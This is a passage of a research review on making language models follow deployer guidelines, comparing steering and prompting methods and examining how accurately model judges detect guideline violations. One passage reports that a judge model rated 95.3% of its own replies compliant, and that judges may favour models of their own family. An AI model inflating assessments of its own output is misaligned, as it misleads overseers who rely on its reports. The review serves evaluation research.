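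This is closely related to contrastive training. With $\alpha = 1$ and no guideline in the second prompt, the formula exaggerates the guideline's effect just as MIPO's ideal trained model does, but one token at a time. Like MIPO, it can only exaggerate a difference that already exists.

The formula can also favour strange words. A word with a probability of 0.001 under the expert prompt and 0.000001 under the adversarial one scores 1.0, three times the score of "ibuprofen". A common safeguard is to consider only words that are fairly probable under the expert prompt.

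Contrastive decoding needs no training, and a deployer can change $\alpha$ for each request. MCA can also combine contrasts for several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but each objective needs its own pair of prompts, which adds computation. The three benchmarks below cover prompting and activation steering in detail but don't include contrastive decoding, so they don't show how it compares.

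### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering usually starts from the same kind of data as contrastive training. The developer runs the model on pairs of texts that do and don't show the desired behaviour, and records the activations at some layer. The simplest method takes the average difference between the two:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(y_i^+) - h(y_i^-)\big), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

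Here $h(y)$ is the model's activation on text $y$, a list of thousands of numbers, and $v$ is the steering vector. While the model writes, the developer replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h'$. If activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) on good answers and (1, 0) on bad ones, $v$ would be (2, 1). With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation of (1, 2) would become (2, 2.5).

This basic version applies the same vector at the same strength whatever the query. A vector built from the tutor's headache answers would also affect the answer to a question about medicine in ancient Egypt, where the guideline requires no change. Some newer methods adjust the strength according to the activations at each token.

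A developer can also train the vector instead of calculating it as an average. One such method, RePS, keeps the model's weights fixed and optimises the vector on preference pairs, so it is also a form of contrastive training.

### Steering towards more specific targets

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models remain controllable as the target becomes more specific. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of specificity. For enthusiasm, the level 1 target is to be highly enthusiastic, level 2 is to use celebratory emphasis, and level 3 is to include the word "hooray". Each domain has eight targets per level, and each target has 70 training pairs and 30 test questions.

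The tests used Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all instruction-trained. GPT-4.1-mini gave each response three scores from 0 to 4, for showing the target, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The harmonic mean of the three scores drops sharply if any one of them is low. The table shows the published harmonic means, averaged over the three models and three domains.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
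|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three example pairs | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Average difference | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Activation steering matched a plain prompt at level 1, but the average-difference vector almost completely failed at level 3. The vector can make a model sound enthusiastic but can't reliably make it say "hooray". RePS had the same training pairs available and did much better, though it was still far behind a prompt. Training on the contrast therefore seems to capture specific targets that averaging misses.

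Increasing the strength doesn't solve this. It often makes the target behaviour more visible, but past a certain point the model follows instructions less well and writes less fluently. Xu and colleagues found that at level 3 the target score often stayed low even after instruction following and fluency had declined. "Never recommend a medicine" is probably closer to level 3 than to level 1, since naming one drug is enough to break it. However, a ban may work differently from a required word.

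### Steering in practical tasks

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) cover more practical tasks in their benchmark, *RealControlBench*. For instruction following, they used five rules that a program can check, including writing only in lowercase, using no commas and ending with "Hope this helps!" To build a steering vector for each rule, they compared the model's activations on 1,014 questions with and without the rule in the prompt. They then applied the vector while the model answered new questions with no rule in the prompt.

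In the tool-use test, the model had to call a tool, ask for missing details or decline, much as in *DiaTool-DPO*. The steering vectors came from 8,100 contrasting pairs of these actions. Other tests covered mathematics and judging whether an agent's next command was safe. The table shows percentages for no control, a prompt and the best activation method on each test. Picking the best of five or six methods after seeing the results makes activation steering look slightly better than it is.

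| Test | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five writing rules | 3.2 / 95.6 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 90.9 / 28.0 | 0.5 / 89.9 / 34.0 |
| First tool decision | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 |
| Decision and follow-up both right | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Tool use over several turns | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
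| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.4 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 48.6 / 52.1 / 51.8 | 50.4 / 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Recognising unsafe commands | 37.2 / 46.9 / 48.3 | 34.7 / 51.1 / 46.1 | 33.8 / 48.9 / 51.1 |

Prompting was clearly the best method for the writing rules. No activation method produced the fixed ending on any model, which fits SteerEval's finding about specific targets. Qwen made slightly better first decisions about tools with steering than with prompting, but it completed fewer of the requests.

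Activation steering did best on mathematics, where a prompt can't include much guidance on how to get the right answer. Even there, the gains were small and didn't transfer reliably between problem sets. All five methods tested on Qwen improved its MATH500 score, but none improved its AMC 2023 score. Activation steering sometimes beat the other methods on multi-turn tool use and on recognising unsafe commands, but its scores were too low for a deployer to rely on.

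Cai and colleagues also tried to shorten the models' mathematical reasoning. One activation method made Llama's reasoning 22.8% shorter but cut its accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt shortened the reasoning more, by 29.6%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

### Damage to other abilities

A steering vector can change more than its target because a model may represent several traits along similar directions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check for such side effects. It compares 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, targeting 500 concepts. Each concept has 72 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. Most of the methods steer activations, but the paper also tests prompting and imitation training.

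The comparison covers eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. Each is scored as the loss relative to the uncontrolled model, as a fraction of that measure's full range, and the overall side effect is the average of these scores. An overall side effect of 0.12 means that the model lost, on average, 12% of a measure's range. Most methods were tested at many strengths, since a single strength can make a method look better or worse than it is.

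No activation method, at either model size, expressed the concept more strongly than Yang and colleagues' main prompting method without also causing more damage on average. The strongest competitor, A-PSR, learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength at each token. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average side effect of 0.12. Prompting's advantage depends little on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both concept strength and average damage. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 88.6% for the smaller model and 92.1% for the larger.

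The table shows part of a separate test on the smaller model, with each method set to the strength that worked best overall. The first three columns show changes on English prompts, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
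|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Imitation training (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

RePS gained about as much as the prompt but reduced relevance and fluency far more. A-PSR gained more than either. This is an advantage of activation steering, because a deployer can increase the strength to go further than the prompt does. For most methods in this test, the concept carried over to other languages fairly well, but the damage to relevance and fluency grew.

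The prompts for these targets instructed the model to include the concept even where it didn't answer the question, so some loss of relevance was part of the task. A deployer's guideline would rarely require that, so its side effects could be smaller.

LoRA and full fine-tuning, the benchmark's two forms of training, used only responses that expressed the concept. Yang and colleagues therefore compared imitation with prompting, but they didn't test training a model's weights on the contrast between responses that express the concept and responses that don't.

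### When each method is the better choice

For most deployers, a system prompt is the right place to start. It was the best or close to the best method in all three steering benchmarks, did little damage and handled very specific rules. But these benchmarks used instruction-trained models, and the rules didn't conflict much with what the models had already learned. When a guideline does conflict with the model's habits, or the prompt doesn't work often enough, contrastive training on supplied guidelines makes more sense. CoSAlign's results are the best evidence for this, although its model also broke its guidelines more often than the prompted model did. A developer with one rule that should never change can train it into the model.

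Reflect-Reasoning suits principles that take judgment to apply, such as a code of medical ethics, especially if an auditor wants to read the model's reasons. But Bell and colleagues warn that those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The method also cannot rank principles by importance, and it produces about six times as many output tokens as a system prompt. A clinic could probably accept slower, more careful answers, but a tutor for young children needs short ones.

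Activation steering is better when a deployer can access the model's internals and wants to adjust a broad trait, such as enthusiasm, by degrees. It would be a poor way to enforce a rule such as "never recommend a medicine". Contrastive decoding may suit a deployer who has a good prompt but no training data, and who needs to vary how strongly the prompt affects the output, but this is a guess based on how the method works.

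None of these four studies compares the main ways of training a model to follow supplied guidelines. A fair test would train separate copies of one model with SAMI, CoSAlign's reversed preferences and Reflect-Reasoning, using the same training guidelines. Every copy would then answer the same queries under opposing held-out guidelines, and be measured on switching, violations and side effects. Reflect-Reasoning uses many more tokens per answer, so the other copies should also get a chance to revise their drafts. Otherwise, the extra tokens alone could explain better results from Reflect-Reasoning.

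## How far can controllability scores be trusted?

Even a fair comparison of training methods depends on accurate scores, and a judge that misses a violation scores the response as compliant.

### Judges miss violations

To measure how often judges overlook violations, researchers need conversations where they already know which turns are violations. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) created such customer-service conversations in *COMPLIBENCH* by corrupting the guidelines that a simulated agent follows. They began with real companies' guidelines and had a language model write more. For each conversation, they replaced 30% of the steps in the agent's workflow with incompatible versions, and half the time they also replaced a conditional rule. The clinic's assistant, for example, might get "ask for the patient's date of birth" instead of "ask about other medicines". The simulation records which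 guideline governs each turn, so any turn under a corrupted guideline counts as a violation of the original.

Yang and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by keeping a corrupted guideline only if one model confirmed that it had changed the agent's reply and another model, checking that reply against the original guideline, missed the violation. The 318 finished conversations average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. For every turn, each judge had to name the original guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. The table shows the percentage of violations that each judge detected, then the percentage of conversations in which it got every turn right.

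| Judge | Detected, healthcare | Detected, insurance | Detected, airline | All right, healthcare | All right, insurance | All right, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.8 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 81.8 | 39.4 | 28.8 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 17.1 |
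| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned as a judge | 88.7 | 86.6 | 88.5 | 45.7 | 39.4 | 51.5 |

The last three columns make the judges look worse than they are. If a judge is right on 95% of turns and its errors are independent, it will get every turn right in only about 43% of conversations of this length. The detection rates are more informative, although a judge could score 100% by flagging everything. Kimi K2.5, for example, detected 87–93% of violations but was fully right on only 73–79% of compliant turns.

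GPT-4o's results are the most worrying for the studies of contrastive training, because both CoSAlign and IOPO used it as a judge. But they had it judge single responses, which is probably easier than following a long procedure through a conversation. Of the violations that GPT-5 missed, 70% came from matching the reply to the wrong guideline. The agent had done something that a different step of the workflow called for, so the reply looked compliant.

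Language models, not people, checked the planted violations in this benchmark. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) shows why a human check matters. The researchers had a model write 55 nested if-then procedures from human customer-service conversations, then planted violations by changing a number, swapping one action for another or applying the rule for a different kind of customer. A manual check confirmed 1,982 of the 2,288 planted violations, or 87%. The final test has 1,982 violations and as many compliant replies, so the researchers apparently discarded the unconfirmed violations. Without the check, about 13% of the planted violations would have been mislabelled, and a judge would have scored lower for classifying them correctly.

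Six models from 2024 and 2025 were between 68% and 76% accurate on the English version of this test, where guessing would give 50%. Ghazarian and colleagues also had each judge first identify the instruction a reply was following and then compare it with the correct one. Five of the six became less accurate, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 73% to 56%. This fits GPT-5's errors, where the judge also had trouble identifying the relevant rule.

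### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people label a sample of the same responses, researchers can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from epidemiology. Let $q_1$ be the share of compliant responses that the judge accepts, $q_0$ the share of violations that it catches and $p$ the compliance rate it reports. The corrected compliance rate is

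$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For example, suppose the judge accepts 95% of compliant responses and catches 60% of violations. If the true compliance rate is 80%, the measured rate is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 84\%$, and the formula corrects this to $0.44/0.55 = 80\%$. If training then raises true compliance to 90%, the measured rate rises to 89.5%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 10.

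In this example the judge understates the gain but gets its direction right, because its error rates are the same before and after training. When the error rates differ, even the direction can be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology exam questions. With one of the judges, the formula's denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using a single set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Contrastive training often changes the tone and length of a model's answers, which could easily change how often a judge misreads them. A study should therefore have people label responses from both the trained and the untrained model.

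Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples can be enough for a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, given a judge that rejects 70% of bad responses, accepts 90% of good ones and reports a rate of 30%. This assumes the judge has scored enough responses that sampling them adds no uncertainty. A judge close to guessing would need far more labels, and replacing it would be better.

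### People disagree about what complies

The correction treats human labels as the truth, but people can disagree about borderline responses, such as the tutor's "something for the pain".

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how much of a judgment a written principle determines. They had a model write principles to explain people's choices between two responses in three datasets, then used these to predict other choices in the same data. A model given the full list of principles predicted 64.5% of the choices correctly, against 50% for guessing. Removing weak principles and rewriting unclear ones raised this only to 65.5%.

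The researchers also had a model pick the better response under each of the same principles separately, then took a majority vote. The vote matched the choice of the model given the full list in 73% of cases, or 78% after the rewriting. The principles alone therefore didn't determine many of the choices, which also depended on how much weight the model gave each principle.

Models also disagreed about single principles. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% or 73% of the time (the paper gives both figures). But a single model judging the same pair twice gave the same answer only about 80% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from inconsistency within each model, which a researcher can reduce by asking each model several times and taking the majority answer. Most of the rest probably comes from models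 interpreting the principle differently, which repeating the question won't fix.

These principles came from data on general preferences, which may follow no clear rule. A deployer's guideline should be easier to apply, but even a carefully written one leaves room for interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, asked three models whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. The models' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

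In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response left them out, and o3 rated it compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude rated the omission a violation of the rule on factual accuracy. The researchers concluded that most such disagreements came from different interpretations, not mistakes. They had built the scenarios to make principles conflict, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary queries.

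Human experts can disagree even more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between responses, and they disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Much of the disagreement was systematic, because the experts worked from different clinical frameworks, so averaging their ratings would hide a real dispute about what a good answer is. They might have agreed more if they had been rating compliance with a guideline rather than quality.

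The best remedy is to find these disputes before testing. Several people can label the same responses independently, and whoever wrote the guideline can settle the disputed cases and add them to it as examples. For the tutor, the rule might become "never recommend a medicine, even indirectly". If disputes remain, a study can report results for clear and disputed cases separately.

### Many guidelines at once

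Tests often give the model one guideline at a time, but a real deployer may have fifteen. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) measured the effect of adding instructions in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. They attached ten instructions to each of 538 queries, such as using no commas or writing at least 50 words, and made smaller sets by removing some at random. A program checked whether the model followed each instruction, so judge error didn't affect the results. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of its instructions on average when given two, and 66% when given ten. Mixtral 8x7B fell from 56% to 39%.

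The researchers excluded combinations that were impossible to satisfy, but they attribute part of the fall in compliance to "soft conflicts", pairs of instructions that are difficult to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. To measure these, they gave the model each pair separately and counted the responses that broke at least one of the two instructions. A set's conflict score is the total of these counts for all its pairs, divided by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten, and sets with higher scores had lower compliance.

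This is weaker evidence for conflict than it seems. Each instruction in a set of ten has nine others to conflict with, compared with one in a set of two, so the score should rise about ninefold even if the typical pair is no harder. It rose 8.5-fold. The score also counts failures on instructions that are difficult on their own. If a model follows each of two instructions 88% of the time and its failures are independent, it breaks at least one in $1 - 0.88^2 = 23\%$ of responses. This is almost the same as the average score for two instructions, assuming the counts are shares of responses. Subtracting each instruction's failure rate when given alone would be a better test of conflict.

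Elder and colleagues suspect that the number of instructions itself also matters. They found no consistent tendency for models to neglect instructions in the middle of a list. If guidelines conflict, a deployer could fix the problem by rewriting them, but if the model can't keep track of fifteen rules, the deployer needs a shorter list.

They also tried to improve compliance by having the model write five revisions and a judge choose the best. With ten instructions, this raised Llama's rate from 66% to 70%. Choosing with the checking program instead would have raised it to 75%, so the judge, which was 73% accurate, missed about half of the possible gain.

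Most of these instructions concern format and have little to do with one another or the query. The fall could be smaller for compatible principles like "be honest" and "be respectful". A deployer can find out only by testing its full set of guidelines together.

### What a held-out guideline rules out

A model can score well on a guideline it has never seen without having learned to follow guidelines in general. Testing on a held-out guideline rules out the possibility that the model has only memorised what to do for each training guideline. Other explanations require other changes to the test:

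| What is new in the test | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The guideline | The model memorised a response to each training guideline |
| The template or author | The model learned to recognise one way of writing guidelines |
| The kind of guideline | The model learned to change, say, only its style |
| The judge | The model learned what one judge likes |

CoSApien was therefore a much stronger test of CoSAlign than the automatic one, which kept the same kind of guideline and the same judge.

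Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge has the same problem. They trained it on 1,400 examples from the airline domain, with reasoning written by GPT-5, and it also did well on healthcare and insurance. But the same pipeline produced the training and test data, so the judge may have learned what this pipeline's violations look like. On whole conversations, Gemini 3 Pro beat the judge in two of the three domains, although they claim in the abstract that it outperforms leading models.

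Using the same judge for training and evaluation can create a false gain. Suppose the judge is biased toward answers that sound warm and confident. Training on its preferences makes every answer warmer. On a held-out guideline such as "never recommend a medicine", the judge may then prefer the trained model's answers even if they recommend medicines just as often. Correcting for length, as Fränken and colleagues did for SAMI, removes one such bias but not the others.

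Switching judges helps, but judges have consistent biases. In *SpecEval* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and scores for the same model and specification could differ by more than 0.09 between judges. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, cites evidence that judges can recognise models from their own family and give them higher scores. It requires reports to name the judge model, and gives full credit only if they also disclose any changes to that model.

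In one of TOD-ProcBench's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged replies from six models, including its own, and rated 95.3% of its own replies as compliant. Earlier, it had distinguished compliant replies from violations with 76% accuracy. If it recognised every compliant reply, that accuracy would mean it caught only 52% of violations. The corrected compliance rate would then be 91%, and the model would be breaking its instructions about twice as often as its score suggests. This estimate is rough because the model may make different errors on its own replies than on planted violations.

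A useful check is to show the judge the same responses without the guideline. If the trained model wins just as often, the judge probably prefers its answers regardless of the guideline. SAMI passed this check in Govande's experiments. A researcher could go further and show the judge a different guideline from the one the model received. A model that follows its own guideline should then have little advantage.

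### Rare violations

Suppose the clinic's assistant has 15 guidelines and follows each one in 99% of its responses. If violations of different guidelines are independent, the share of responses that follow all 15 is

$$0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$$

Out of 10,000 responses, about 1,400 would break at least one guideline. In a conversation of ten responses, the chance of no violation is about 22%. For 99% of responses to comply with every guideline, the assistant would have to follow each one 99.93% of the time.

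Violations may not be independent. The share of fully compliant responses could range from 85%, if no two violations occurred in the same response, to 99%, if they always occurred together. Researchers should therefore count fully compliant responses directly instead of estimating the number from the separate rates for each guideline.

An average can also hide one guideline that the model often breaks. If the model follows 14 guidelines perfectly and the fifteenth 85% of the time, its average is 99%. Breaking the fifteenth guideline 15% of the time might not matter if it is "be concise", but would be dangerous if it is "check for other medicines before you recommend one".

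Small tests can't show that a violation is very rare. If a model breaks no guideline in 200 independent responses, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 responses without a violation. These should come from the queries most likely to cause one, since 3,000 questions about opening hours would reveal little about whether the model follows a guideline on drug interactions.

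When violations are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real violations it catches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses contain a violation, and the judge catches 60% of violations but also flags 5% of compliant responses. It will flag 60 real violations and 495 compliant responses, so only about 11% of its flags will be right. People would need to check the flagged responses, and also a random sample of the rest to estimate how many violations the judge missed.

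### What a study should report

A sound study of controllability should report:

- the full text of the guidelines, who wrote them, and how the test guidelines differ from the training ones;
- the judge's model, version and prompt, and whether it also helped to make the training data;
- how often the judge misses violations and raises false alarms, checked against human labels for each model in the comparison;
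- how often the people who provided those labels agreed, and the results on disputed cases;
- how the same model behaves without the guideline and under an opposing one, including how helpful it is and what else changes;
- compliance with as many guidelines as a deployer would really use, including the share of responses that follow all of them;
- violations of each guideline by severity, with an upper limit on the rate where the test found none;
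- raw scores with confidence intervals, since a normalised average like CITA's depends on which other methods are in the comparison.
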